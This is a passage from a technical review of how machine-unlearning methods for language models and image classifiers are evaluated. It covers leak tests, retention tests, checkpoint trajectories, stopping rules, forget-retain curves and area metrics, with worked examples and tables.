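The study also compares these rates only with a model trained on the authors, not with one that was never trained on them. In its showcase example, SimNPO's model gave Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the surname. For a question about how an author's LGBTQ+ identity influenced his work, the study counted a general remark about exploring identity as a leak. Other replies are hard to explain by guessing, such as AltPO's model correctly naming the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award. Some knowledge clearly survived, but without the second comparison nobody can tell how much of the 73 to 84 per cent it accounts for.

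The clever prompts don't explain the whole gap either, because the style that Gupta and colleagues call direct, which is close to just asking the question, produced leaks in 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of cases. Part of the gap probably comes from the change of measure, since forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers, while the leak rate depends on what the model writes.

When Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 plain questions into seven languages, only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95 per cent) counted as leaks. German had the highest rate at 10 per cent, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. In this test, a reply counted as a leak if it shared enough words with the correct answer, so the figure isn't comparable with the English ones. If the correct answers stayed in English, a right answer in Arabic would share almost no words with them and would count as forgotten.

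Peleg and colleagues found much less leakage from hostile prompts. For models trained to forget with SUITE's full range of questions, adding role play, other jailbreaks and questions in French and Spanish to the test raised the share of facts counted as known by at most two percentage points. The test already counted a fact as known if any of 45 ordinary attempts drew it out, which left less for a jailbreak to find. The training had also covered many wordings. A broad set of ordinary questions may therefore catch most of what these attacks catch, though stronger attacks could find more.

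Recovery prompts can err in the other direction by supplying the knowledge they are meant to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations give a model so much new information that they re-teach the knowledge during the test. They also found that results vary greatly between tasks.

### What the model should keep

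MMLU and similar exams are an easy test of retention because most of their questions have nothing to do with the forget set. When Peleg and colleagues had a model unlearn all four SUITE topics one after another, its MMLU accuracy ended between 57.2 and 58.9 per cent with all five methods, compared with 58.0 for the original. But on questions closer to the forgotten topics, which covered other facts about the same people and things, the original scored 44.0 per cent and the unlearned models scored between 17.3 and 38.7. A forget-retain curve based on MMLU would show almost none of this drop.

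Knowledge close to the forget set is harder to keep because it shares names, context and presumably internal features with it. SUITE sorts its retain questions into 16 tiers by their distance from the forget set. For the Challenger topic, the nearest tier covers the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. More distant tiers cover the Columbia disaster, then other accidents and space missions. The five most distant tiers never appear in training.

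The next table gives the percentage of retain questions answered correctly by each of the models trained on the simpler question set.

| Method | Related topics, training questions | Related topics, new questions | Same shuttle | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44 | 86 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16 | 85 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 | 12 | 87 |
| Gradient difference | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0 | 64 |
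| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 | 0 | 88 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0 | 84 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 32.0 | 0 | 87 |

NPO came first by 30 points and far outscored the original model on questions from its own training, because it had learned the answers during unlearning. It came fifth of six on new questions about the same topics, well below the original. Evaluators should be suspicious of a retention score above the original model's, and retention has to be tested on questions that were not used in training.

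SUITE also tests whether unlearning harms answers to questions that share only wording with the forget questions. One group keeps the form of the forget questions but changes the subject, such as asking how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished a race. Another uses words from the forget set in an unrelated sense, as in a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. The original model answered 70 per cent of this second group correctly, and the gradient-difference model 42 per cent. The RMU model broke down at every capitalized "Challenger" but was unaffected by the same word in lower case.

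Some of this damage came from the training questions rather than the methods. When Peleg and colleagues trained on SUITE's own questions, the share of facts that NPO's model could still produce in any form fell from 96 to 12 per cent, and gradient difference's average retention rose from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent. RMU's model could still produce all 25 facts. This training had made the reverse form of question familiar, but the indirect form was still new.

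Multiple-choice exams can also miss damage to a model's ability to write. Fan and colleagues added two tests that need written answers: IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found that NPO and RMU had similar retention when averaged across several multiple-choice exams, although NPO scored 46 per cent on MMLU and RMU scored 60. NPO did much worse than RMU on the written tests. DPO had seemed no better than NPO and its relatives on MMLU, but it stayed close to the original model on the written tests. When Fan and colleagues averaged all the formats, RMU and similar methods balanced forgetting and retention best, while NPO and its relatives came last despite having the best forgetting scores.

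Neither a forget score nor a retain score shows how the model responds when someone asks about the forgotten topic. Peleg and colleagues counted gibberish answers separately. After a Llama model had unlearned the four topics, 84 per cent of its answers to forget questions were gibberish with gradient difference, 25 per cent with NPO and none with JensUn++, which trains the model to say that it can't verify the information. Some of the other models gave readable answers that were false and damaging to a real person.

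### Testing the metric itself

Dorna and colleagues found that the truth ratio detected knowledge better than word overlap did, using small Llama models whose training they controlled. They trained 30 models on the facts in varied forms, including biographies, question-answer pairs and paraphrases. They trained another 30 on similar-looking text without the facts, so that a metric couldn't separate the two groups just by detecting familiarity with the biography format.

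They measured the separation with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. If $P$ is the group with the knowledge, $N$ the group without it and $m$ the metric, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{n \in N} \left( \mathbf{1}[m(p) > m(n)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[m(p) = m(n)] \right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With 30 models in each group there are 900 pairs. Word overlap's AUC of 0.79 means that the model with the knowledge got the higher score in about 711 of them. Its weakness is that an ignorant model can match most of a sentence while getting the fact wrong, as the answer with the invented occupations did. The judge in Gupta and colleagues' study may share this weakness, since its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with word overlap.

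Dorna and colleagues also used the two groups to choose the cut-off between "knows" and "doesn't know", picking the value that classified the most models correctly. Gupta and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.2 without checking it this way.

A second test checks whether a metric's result stays valid after someone alters the model. Storing the weights with less precision adds no knowledge, so it shouldn't turn a pass into a fail. Word overlap scored 0.93 out of 1 for this change, but only 0.48 when the researchers retrained the models on the forget set, because many models it had rated as unlearned learned the facts faster than a model that had never seen them.

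An evaluator can screen individual questions in the same way, by giving them to models with and without the knowledge and dropping any that both answer equally well. This would probably remove the question about Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace. But the screening needs more than one unlearning method. In Gupta and colleagues' study, most prompts that produced strong leaks under one method did not do so under another, and the correlations between methods ranged from −0.02 to 0.29.

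### Matching the questions to the aim

For a deletion request, the useful questions are those that the original model and a model retrained without the deleted data answer differently. They should be open-ended and asked in several wordings, and both models should get the same number of attempts. The most important retention questions cover the facts closest to the deleted ones. If the request covers a public figure's medical history, the model should still answer questions about the person's career correctly, and it should not replace the medical history with false claims about the person's health.

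Tests for hazardous knowledge should look for the worst case, because one usable answer may be enough to do harm. Multiple-choice questions are a quick first screen, since a model that still answers them correctly has not lost the knowledge. If the model can no longer answer them, the evaluator should ask open, reverse and multi-step questions, sample many answers to each, and count a fact as known if any answer reveals it. To estimate how many of those successes are guesses or inferences from ordinary science, the evaluator can put the same questions to a model trained on data with the hazardous material filtered out. The retain set should include questions on introductory virology and computer security, where RMU did the most damage, as well as tests of written answers.

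Repairing a model that learned from bad data is the only case in which a refusal or a wrong answer on the forget set usually counts as a failure. The evaluator needs questions about examples the model has not seen, where training on the bad data would lead to a different answer than training on the correct data. It helps to count correct answers, old errors and new errors separately. If a classifier that had learned to call some cats dogs calls them horses after unlearning, the old error is gone but the model still needs repair.

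## Recording the unlearning run from start to finish

Once an evaluator has chosen a reference model and a set of questions, they can test the model on the same questions during unlearning as well as at the end. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at one step of the run, and the *erasure trajectory* is the sequence of forget and retain scores across all the checkpoints. The trajectory shows whether stopping earlier or later would have changed the verdict on a method.

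In this invented example, methods A and B unlearn the same forget set from the same original model. A retrained model answers 25 per cent of the forget questions correctly, so that is the target. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Step | A, forget | A, retain | B, forget | B, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 50 | 60 | 69 | 70 | 64 |
| 100 | 40 | 66 | 50 | 62 |
| 150 | 25 | 60 | 30 | 61.5 |
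| 200 | 10 | 48 | 25 | 61 |

At step 100, A is closer to the target than B and has kept four points more. At step 200, B is exactly on target, while A is 15 points past it and has kept 13 points less. Which model does better therefore depends on the number of steps chosen. If each run stops when it first reaches 25 per cent, A keeps 60 per cent and B keeps 61, but A gets there 50 steps sooner.

### What to save and score

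The record should begin at step 0, with the original model answering exactly the questions that later checkpoints will answer. After that, the spacing between measurements should depend on how fast the scores change. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) logged scores at all 120 steps, which is practical for a small image classifier. Putting 45 versions of every question to a large language model 120 times would be impractical. The evaluator can instead take a quick score, such as the loss on a fixed sample, every few steps and save the weights at wider intervals. The evaluator can then run slower tests, such as written answers or membership inference, on the saved checkpoints around any sudden change.

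Saving checkpoints also takes a lot of storage. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 20 checkpoints take about 320 gigabytes. A method that trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, needs far less storage because only the adapter changes between checkpoints.

Partohaghighi and colleagues recorded four quantities. The first two are the largest gap on any single example and the average KL divergence between the model's predictions on the forget set and those of a retrained model. The other two are accuracy on held-out test images and *drift*, the distance between the current weights and the original ones. Drift is useful because the weights can still be changing when every score is steady. For a language model, the evaluator would also test retain questions close to the forgotten topic and record the share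 of answers that are gibberish.

Methods are hard to compare by step count, because one may process only forget examples at each step while another also processes a batch of retained ones. It helps to record the number of forget examples seen and the computing time as well. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, found that a smaller learning rate changed the model more gradually and left more checkpoints near their intended stopping point. If a method lowers its learning rate towards the end of a run, the checkpoint at step 100 of a 200-step run will differ from the final model of a 100-step run.

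Early stopping has to be off for the diagnosis, because a run that ends as soon as it reaches the target can't show what the method would have done next. In the invented example, method B's record ends at the step where it reaches 25 per cent. With another 50 steps, the method might have overshot as badly as A. Partohaghighi and colleagues switched off their usual stopping rule for this reason. The developer can switch early stopping back on for the run that produces the model people will use.

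They also repeated each run with five random seeds. The evaluator should calculate any timing measure for each run separately before averaging. If five runs all drop abruptly but at different steps, the average of their curves slopes gently downwards, although no single run did. Five seeds also leave some uncertainty. If the time to reach the target has a standard deviation of 14 steps, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 6 steps.

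### Measuring overshoot, rebound and oscillation

Let $a(t)$ be the forget accuracy at step $t$, $a^*$ the target and $T$ the last step. The *time to first reach* the target is

$$t^* = \min\{t : a(t) \le a^*\}$$

and three further measures describe what happens from then on:

$$\text{overshoot} = a^* - \min_{t \ge t^*} a(t)$$

$$\text{rebound} = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{t \ge t^*} a(t) - a^*\Big)$$

$$\text{oscillation} = \sum_{t=t^*}^{T-1} |a(t+1) - a(t)|$$

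Rebound is how far the forget accuracy later climbs back above the target, which would mean that some of the forgotten knowledge has returned during the run. Method A reaches the target at step 150, overshoots by 15 points and does not rebound. Its oscillation is also 15 points, even though its accuracy only falls, because oscillation counts steady movement as well as swings. Oscillation also grows with the number of steps that remain after the run reaches the target, so comparisons are fairest between runs that reach it at about the same time.

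Partohaghighi and colleagues use almost the same measures, but apply them to a distance instead of an accuracy. Their $d(t)$ is the largest gap on any forget example between the predictions of the unlearned model and those of the retrained one, and the target is $d(t) \le 0.22$. They define overshoot as the highest value of $d$ after it first reaches the target, minus 0.22. Unlike the accuracy-based measures, $d$ does not show whether the model is recovering what it had forgotten or has forgotten too much, because it can rise in either case.

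The experiment compared two unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 image classifier. The forget set was 10 per cent of the training images, chosen for their strong influence on the model. AGU changes weights more when they are more sensitive to the forget set. Partohaghighi and colleagues propose SRAGU, which does the same but limits changes in layers whose weights have a statistical pattern that the researchers associate with instability.

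| Measure | AGU | SRAGU |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to first reach the target | 92 ± 14 | 72 ± 10 |
| Largest later rise above the target | 0.047 ± 0.012 | 0.019 ± 0.006 |
| Oscillation | 0.189 ± 0.032 | 0.118 ± 0.019 |
| Average KL divergence at step 60 | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Average KL divergence at step 120 | 0.198 | 0.158 |
| Test accuracy at step 120, per cent | 91.6 | 93.0 |

At step 60, AGU and SRAGU have about the same average divergence from the retrained model. By step 120, AGU has lost part of its progress but SRAGU has not. Measuring only at step 60 would have missed this difference. SRAGU also oscillates less, even though it has more steps left after reaching the target.

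I would trust these definitions more than the figures.

The largest gap under AGU reaches its minimum at around step 60, but AGU's average time to first reach the target is 92 steps, which is hard to reconcile. Test accuracy stays above 91 per cent throughout this experiment, but is about 63 per cent for both methods in the paper's main comparison, which uses the same classifier, data and type of forget set.

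### Examples that reach their targets at different times

An average can exactly match the target even when hardly any individual examples do. If the model is still too confident on half of the forgotten photographs and not confident enough on the other half, the errors can cancel out.

Georgiev and colleagues looked for this by following single examples through a run of SCRUB, the method that pushes a student model away from its teacher on the forget set. For each CIFAR-10 image, they fitted a bell curve to the outputs of retrained models. At steps throughout the run, they calculated how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that curve. A high likelihood means the unlearned models treat the image much as retrained models do. Images reached their best match at different steps, and for many images in the forget set the match then got worse because training went on too long.

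Going back to an earlier checkpoint, as SCRUB's rewinding variant does, doesn't solve this, because at that checkpoint some images have already overshot and others have not gone far enough. SCRUB's objective doesn't set targets for individual examples.

Georgiev and colleagues tested what happens when the objective does contain them. Their *oracle matching* trains the model to minimise

$$\|f_x(\theta) - f_x^{\text{retrained}}\|^2$$

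over the forget set and a sample of the retain set, where $f_x(\theta)$ is the model's output for example $x$ and $f_x^{\text{retrained}}$ is the output of a retrained model. Once an example matches, its loss is zero, and any movement past the target raises the loss again. Images still reached their targets at different speeds, but they generally stayed there, and overshoot was rare. The developer could therefore let the run continue until the slowest examples had caught up.

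Oracle matching is a thought experiment, because anyone who has the retrained model's outputs has already done the retraining. The practical version, *datamodel matching*, predicts those outputs instead:

$$\text{predicted output for } x = f_x(\theta_0) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, $F$ is the forget set and $\beta_i(x)$ estimates how much training on example $i$ changed the output for $x$. The estimates come from training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear regression to the results. Georgiev and colleagues tried between 1,000 and 40,000 such models. They leave this computation out of their main comparison, arguing that a developer needs to do it only once and can reuse the estimates for many deletion requests. A faster estimator needs about a thousandth of the computation but gives worse unlearning.

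The evidence that examples stay forgotten comes from oracle matching, which uses the true outputs of retrained models. Datamodel matching uses predictions of those outputs instead. Its objective is of the same kind, so its examples should also settle, but an example with a bad prediction would settle at the wrong output. Such errors were probably not common in these tests, because datamodel matching did nearly as well as oracle matching on the KLoM score, which compares the outputs of unlearned and retrained models.

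An evaluator can detect the problem with any unlearning method by saving the output for every forget example at each checkpoint. A useful summary gives the share of examples within the range of the retrained models, the share still short of it and the share past it.

### Rules for stopping a run

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of steps or epochs. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but the number doesn't depend on how quickly a particular model forgets. According to Di Gennaro and colleagues, developers of unlearning methods for language models generally run them for a fixed budget and then pick the best of several saved checkpoints on validation data, which requires extra storage and repeated evaluation.

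Stopping at a threshold on the forget score adapts to the run, provided that someone can set the right threshold. In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) stopped unlearning in their image classifiers once accuracy on a random forget set was no more than half a percentage point above the original model's test accuracy. They chose this threshold because the forgotten images would be new to a model retrained without them. On CIFAR-10, the original model's test accuracy was a good substitute for the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, at 82.0 per cent compared with 82.1 per cent. It would be a much less accurate substitute if the forget set contained unusual images, which a retrained model would misclassify more often than the average test image.

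A run may also never reach the threshold. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, a version of gradient difference still had 96.3 per cent forget accuracy at the end, so Shamsian and colleagues reported its last epoch. A comparison table should mark such cases, because the method's high test accuracy then comes from forgetting almost nothing.

Di Gennaro and colleagues built their stopping rule into the unlearning method itself, which they call MASC (margin self-correction). At each position in a forget-set answer, they compare the original next token (a word or part of a word) with the model's most likely alternatives, ten of them in the TOFU experiments:

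$$p = \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \sum_{v \in S} e^{z_v}}$$

where $z$ is the model's raw score for a token, $y$ is the original token and $S$ is the set of alternatives. A position counts as a violation if $p$ is above 0.70, meaning that the model still clearly prefers the original token. The training loss pushes down only on tokens that are above this limit or close to it. During the run, the method calculates the share of violations on 8 to 16 randomly chosen forget examples outside the current batch, and stops when the *monitored violation rate* falls to 0.475 or less.

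That tolerance allows nearly half of the positions to still favour the original token, but to reproduce an answer word for word, the model must produce every token in turn. If a 40-token answer meets the condition, at least 21 of its tokens have a probability of 0.70 or less, so the chance of reproducing all 40 is at most $0.7^{21}$, or about 0.06 per cent. This bound does not cover paraphrases, and some individual answers may not meet the condition because the rule checks an average over a few examples.

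On TOFU, the rule stopped the run after 80.4 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 over five seeds. It stopped after 69.3 ± 16.7 steps on a benchmark built from news articles and after 40.0 ± 0.0 steps on one built from the Harry Potter books. The TOFU runs took 88 seconds, compared with 305 to 983 seconds for six other methods.

Forgetting varied even though the stopping time was consistent. One of the TOFU forget scores, which measures how little the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, averaged 0.629 for MASC. Its standard deviation was 0.142, compared with 0.004 to 0.029 for the other six methods. MASC's forget quality was about 3 × 10⁻⁷, much higher than that of the other methods but still far below the 0.05 threshold. The rule finds a stopping point that takes little compute to reach, but it gives little assurance that the model there resembles a retrained one.

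The violation rate also can't serve as a general alarm for other methods. Over the same amount of forget-set text, it fell steadily under MASC but hardly moved under gradient difference or SimNPO, whose losses do not target it. Even within MASC, the results depend heavily on how a violation is defined. When Di Gennaro and colleagues compared each token with 1,000 alternatives instead of ten, the run stopped at step 74 instead of 82, and the overlap-based forget score fell from 0.700 to 0.365. The larger set changes the training loss as well as the stopping test, so stopping eight steps earlier doesn't fully explain the drop in score.

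### When the exact threshold matters little

Shamsian and colleagues also made a speech-recognition model, Whisper-Tiny, forget one speaker's recordings. They measured forgetting by the word error rate, the percentage of words the model transcribes wrongly, and stopped when it reached 75 per cent on the forget set. That threshold was somewhat arbitrary, but any value from 60 to 80 per cent would have picked a similar checkpoint. The error rate stayed fairly level for the first epochs and then jumped, often crossing that whole range within one epoch.

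The same jump carried the model well past the threshold. With the full method, the average error rate on the forget set rose from 11 per cent in the original model to 96 per cent when the run stopped. Checkpoints saved within the epoch might have included a model closer to 75 per cent. The excess hardly matters here, because a speaker who wants the system to stop transcribing their voice has no reason to object to a higher error rate, and the error rate on other people's speech rose only from 11 to 14 per cent. For a deletion request, the jump would be a serious problem because it could skip the level that a retrained model would show.

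The choice of recordings mattered more than the threshold. One simpler variant of the method reached an error rate of 97 per cent on the recordings it had trained on, but only 64 per cent on new recordings of the same speaker, with large differences between speakers. Applying the threshold to the training recordings had made the method look successful too early, so the trajectory should include forget questions or recordings that the method never trains on.

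### Keeping the test data out of the choice

Choosing which saved checkpoint to report by its test score inflates the result. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 60 per cent on retain questions, and the evaluator tests each on 100 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would average between 67 and 68 per cent. Neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favours methods with more saved checkpoints.

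The remedy is to divide the questions before the run, using one part to choose the stopping point and the other to score the model there. For a language model, the two parts can cover the same forgotten facts in different wordings, but their retain questions should cover different facts. For a classifier, the developer can choose the stopping rule on a practice forget set, drawn from the training data in the same way as the real one, and then apply the rule unchanged to the real request.

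Even a stopping rule that works during training has to be set without looking at test scores. Di Gennaro and colleagues monitor only forget-set training text, never the evaluation questions, but their tolerance is 0.475 for TOFU, 0.55 for the news articles and 0.10 for the books. Someone has to choose this number for each new forget set, and using test scores to choose it would repeat the same mistake. The image threshold of Shamsian and colleagues relies less on the test set, because it depends on only one accuracy figure from the original model, which a separate validation set could supply just as well. Evaluators can still publish test scores for every checkpoint, as long as the stopping rule was final before anyone saw them.

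## Comparing methods by what they keep at each level of forgetting

A stopping rule determines where a run ends, but two methods rarely end at the same level of forgetting. If one has forgotten more and the other has kept more, their final scores don't show which method is better. A *forget-retain curve* plots how much a method keeps at each level of forgetting, so an evaluator can compare methods across the whole curve or only at the level of forgetting that matters.

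### Two ways to draw the curve

The curve that takes the least compute to produce comes from the checkpoints of a single run. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, drew curves this way for gradient ascent, where more steps generally mean more forgetting and more damage. Such a curve doesn't show the effect of a different learning rate or a larger weight on the retain loss, because both settings stay fixed during the run.

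To draw the second kind of curve, the evaluator varies the strength of the method and scores one finished model per value. Wu and colleagues did this with *task vectors*. They trained a copy of the model until it overfitted the forget set, then moved the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\alpha$ sets the strength. One overfitted copy serves for every value of $\alpha$, so the curve costs little. With most other methods, each new strength needs a new run.

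Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) train a second network to split the model's internal activations into many separate features, and pick out those that respond to the author to be forgotten. As the model runs, they subtract these features from its activations, scaled by an adjustable strength. Each new point on the curve then requires only an evaluation.

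The points should be closest together where the curve is steep. In the invented example from the last section, method A loses one point of retention in its first 50 steps and 12 points in its last 50. If the evaluator had skipped step 150 and joined steps 100 and 200 with a straight line, the line would put A's retention at 57 per cent at the 25 per cent forget-accuracy target, although the true figure is 60. That error is three times the real gap between A and B at the target. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, started with a wide range of settings and added intermediate values wherever a small change in a setting changed the results sharply.

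### The Pareto frontier and the tuning budget

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both forgetting and retention and better on one of them. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of models that no other model dominates. In the invented example, A at step 100 (forget accuracy 40, retention 66) dominates B at step 100 (50 and 62), and B at step 200 (25 and 61) dominates A at step 150 (25 and 60). If forgetting past the target doesn't count as an improvement, the joint frontier consists of the original model, A at steps 50 and 100, and B at steps 150 and 200.

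Shkabrii and colleagues drew a frontier for each of seven methods in eight settings, which took about 2,400 hyperparameter combinations and 2,000 hours on H100 processors. They developed one of the methods, PINT, which trains the model so that its internal state before each forget-set word carries as little information as possible about that word.

Trying more settings for a method improves its measured frontier even if the method is no better than the others, just as choosing among more checkpoints inflates a score. If each retention score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of nine settings at a given level of forgetting will score about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Scoring the chosen settings on a second set of questions removes most of this inflation, but a method tested at fewer settings may still miss its good ones, so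 each method also needs the same number of runs.

Equal tuning budgets are hard to define because gradient ascent has only a learning rate to tune, while SimNPO has at least four settings. In a test of removing traces of random noise added during training, Shkabrii and colleagues gave every method nine runs. Gradient ascent got nine learning rates, and each of the other methods got three learning rates combined with three values of one other setting. They scored each run every 25 steps, so these frontiers combine both kinds of curve. For the other benchmarks, they extended each method's ranges until the runs covered the span from almost no forgetting to the target, and they don't report equal numbers of runs.

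### Turning a frontier into an area

To summarise a frontier in one number, Shkabrii and colleagues rescale both scores. Let $F_0$ and $R_0$ be the original model's forget and retain scores, and $F^*$ the target, which is the retrained model's score where there is one and chance otherwise. Then

$$x = \min\left(1, \frac{F_0 - F}{F_0 - F^*}\right), \qquad y = \min\left(1, \frac{R}{R_0}\right), \qquad \text{area} = \int_0^1 y_{\text{best}}(x)\, dx$$

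where $y_{\text{best}}(x)$ is the best retention among models that have forgotten at least as much as $x$. For WMDP, they measure retention on MMLU and count only the part above chance. The area is the average share of retention that the method keeps over all levels of forgetting up to the target, with zero for levels it never reaches.

PINT's mean area was 0.95, and none of the six other methods exceeded 0.90. PINT had the largest area, or came within 1 per cent of it, in six of the eight settings. The comparison used one shared random seed, and PINT's developers chose the tuning ranges, so a difference of a few hundredths could change if another group repeated the comparison with a different seed and ranges.

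The formula caps both $x$ and $y$ at 1. On TOFU, the frontiers of NPO and UNDIAL (which trains the model on its own old predictions with the forget-set words made less likely) rose above the original model because both methods also trained on retain questions that appear in the test. Capping $y$ stops this from adding to the area. Capping $x$ means that overshooting the target neither increases nor reduces the area. A method that jumps straight past the target can therefore have a very large area even if none of its settings produces a model that would pass a privacy test.

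The choice of forget score can change how much retention a method shows at every level of forgetting. On a benchmark that requires a model to forget BBC news articles, every method lost at least a third of its retention before it answered questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained model did. When Shkabrii and colleagues measured forgetting by word-for-word reproduction, PINT matched the retrained model with 91 per cent of its retention intact, gradient ascent with 83 per cent and RMU with 68 per cent.

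### Areas for models that start in different places

Wu and colleagues needed a different kind of area because they compared original models instead of methods. They wanted to know whether a fact is easier to remove if the model learned it from several wordings. A model trained on several wordings also knows the facts better to begin with, so its curve starts somewhere else. *Norm-AUC* corrects for this by dividing every score by its starting value. With $u = F/F_0$ and $r = R/R_0$,

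$$\text{Norm-AUC} = \int_0^1 r(u)\, du$$

If the forget and retain scores shrink at the same rate, then $r = u$ and the area is 0.5, which means the method destroys knowledge indiscriminately. A perfectly selective method scores 1. The area covers forget scores down to zero, well below a retrained model's score.

Their second measure, *AUC*, keeps the raw scores and joins the start of every curve to the point (1, 1) with a straight line:

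$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 R(F)\, dF$$

It is meant to show how much knowledge the model holds in absolute terms. But the added line can make up most of the area. If both scores start at $s$, the area works out as

$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + s^2\,(\text{Norm-AUC} - 0.5)$$

When Wu and colleagues trained a model on one wording of each TOFU fact and tested it on others, it scored 0.12 on average. With that starting score, a Norm-AUC of 0.65 gives an AUC of 0.502, and even perfect selectivity would give only 0.507. All their AUC values for TOFU are 0.50 or 0.51.

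They tested two unlearning methods with three kinds of forget text on four combinations of model and data set. By their count, training on several wordings did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons. Half the comparisons used AUC and half used Norm-AUC, and all four exceptions were in the Norm-AUC half. This is because, whenever Norm-AUC is above 0.5, the formula gives a higher AUC to a model that starts with more knowledge, even if its selectivity is no better. Norm-AUC is therefore the better evidence here, and it still favours several wordings in most cases.

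### What an area can hide

For the invented example, $x = (80 - F)/55$, capped at 1, and $y = R/70$.

| Step | A, forgetting | A, retention | B, forgetting | B, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.364 | 0.986 | 0.182 | 0.914 |
| 100 | 0.727 | 0.943 | 0.545 | 0.886 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.909 | 0.879 |
| 200 | 1 (capped) | 0.686 | 1 | 0.871 |

Joining the checkpoints with straight lines gives an area of 0.957 for A and 0.902 for B. If the evaluator gives no credit for levels between checkpoints, the curves become step functions and the areas fall to 0.935 and 0.887, with A still clearly ahead.

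Yet at the target, B retains 61 per cent and A retains 60. The curves cross at a forget accuracy of about 28 per cent. A retains more before that because B does most of its damage in the first 50 steps, and the area counts those early levels as heavily as the last ones. A's early lead doesn't matter to someone carrying out a deletion request, who will never stop at a forget accuracy of 60 per cent. Area is still useful for judging a method whose users will want different levels of forgetting, so a comparison should report both the area and the retention at the target.

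### Comparing at equal retention

An evaluator can also fix retention and compare forgetting, provided that every model can be brought to the same retention. Tuning each method until it gets there is expensive, and Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found that small changes in hyperparameters often made the model jump past the desired level. They mix the weights after unlearning instead:

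$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

The mixture is the original model at $\alpha = 0$ and the unlearned model at $\alpha = 1$. For each method, the evaluator looks for the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixture still keeps a chosen share $\tau$ of the original model's retain score, then compares the forget scores of the resulting mixtures.

Wang and colleagues measure both forgetting and retention with *extraction strength*. They give the model the question and the opening words of the answer, and find the shortest opening that lets it complete the rest exactly. If a 20-token answer needs an opening of five tokens, the extraction strength is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. They chose this measure after testing how well five candidate measures preserved their rankings of models under four kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and brief retraining.

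The next table gives Llama-2-7B's forget scores on TOFU after mixing; lower scores are better. KL is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data, and PO trains the model to refuse.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.133 | 0.703 | 0.492 |
| Gradient difference | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 |
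| KL | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 |
| PO | 0.239 | 0.550 | 0.740 |
| NPO | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 |

Gradient difference and KL, usually treated as weak baselines, score better than NPO and RMU on two of the three forget sets. Without mixing, gradient ascent had seemed best at forgetting and NPO best at retaining. But gradient ascent had reduced both forget and retain scores to nearly zero, and NPO had left forget scores well above zero, which explains why both disappoint with mixing.

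The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. On paraphrased answers for the 20-author set, gradient difference scored 0.120 and NPO 0.124, so the large gap between them is mostly about exact wording. Retention in the 20-author test was also not quite equal, as the mixtures kept between 85 per cent (gradient ascent) and 95 per cent (RMU) of the original retain score, which gave gradient ascent more room to forget. Mixing also relies on scores changing smoothly with $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues plotted this for gradient ascent, gradient difference, PO and NPO, but not for RMU.

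The choice of $\tau$ can change which method ranks first. On the invented curves, if retention must stay at 66 per cent or more, A can bring forget accuracy down to 40 per cent and B only to about 73. If retention can fall to 61 per cent, B reaches the target of 25 and A gets to 27.5. Wang and colleagues recommend a $\tau$ close to 1, which favours methods that lose little retention early in forgetting.

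### Putting both scores into one number

Many comparisons combine forgetting and retention into a single score for each model. Two obvious scores are the points of forgetting gained minus the points of retention lost, and the ratio of gain to loss. Here are both for the better checkpoints of the invented example.

| Model | Gain | Loss | Gain minus loss | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
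| A, step 50 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| A, step 100 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10 |
| A, step 150 | 55 | 10 | 45 | 5.5 |
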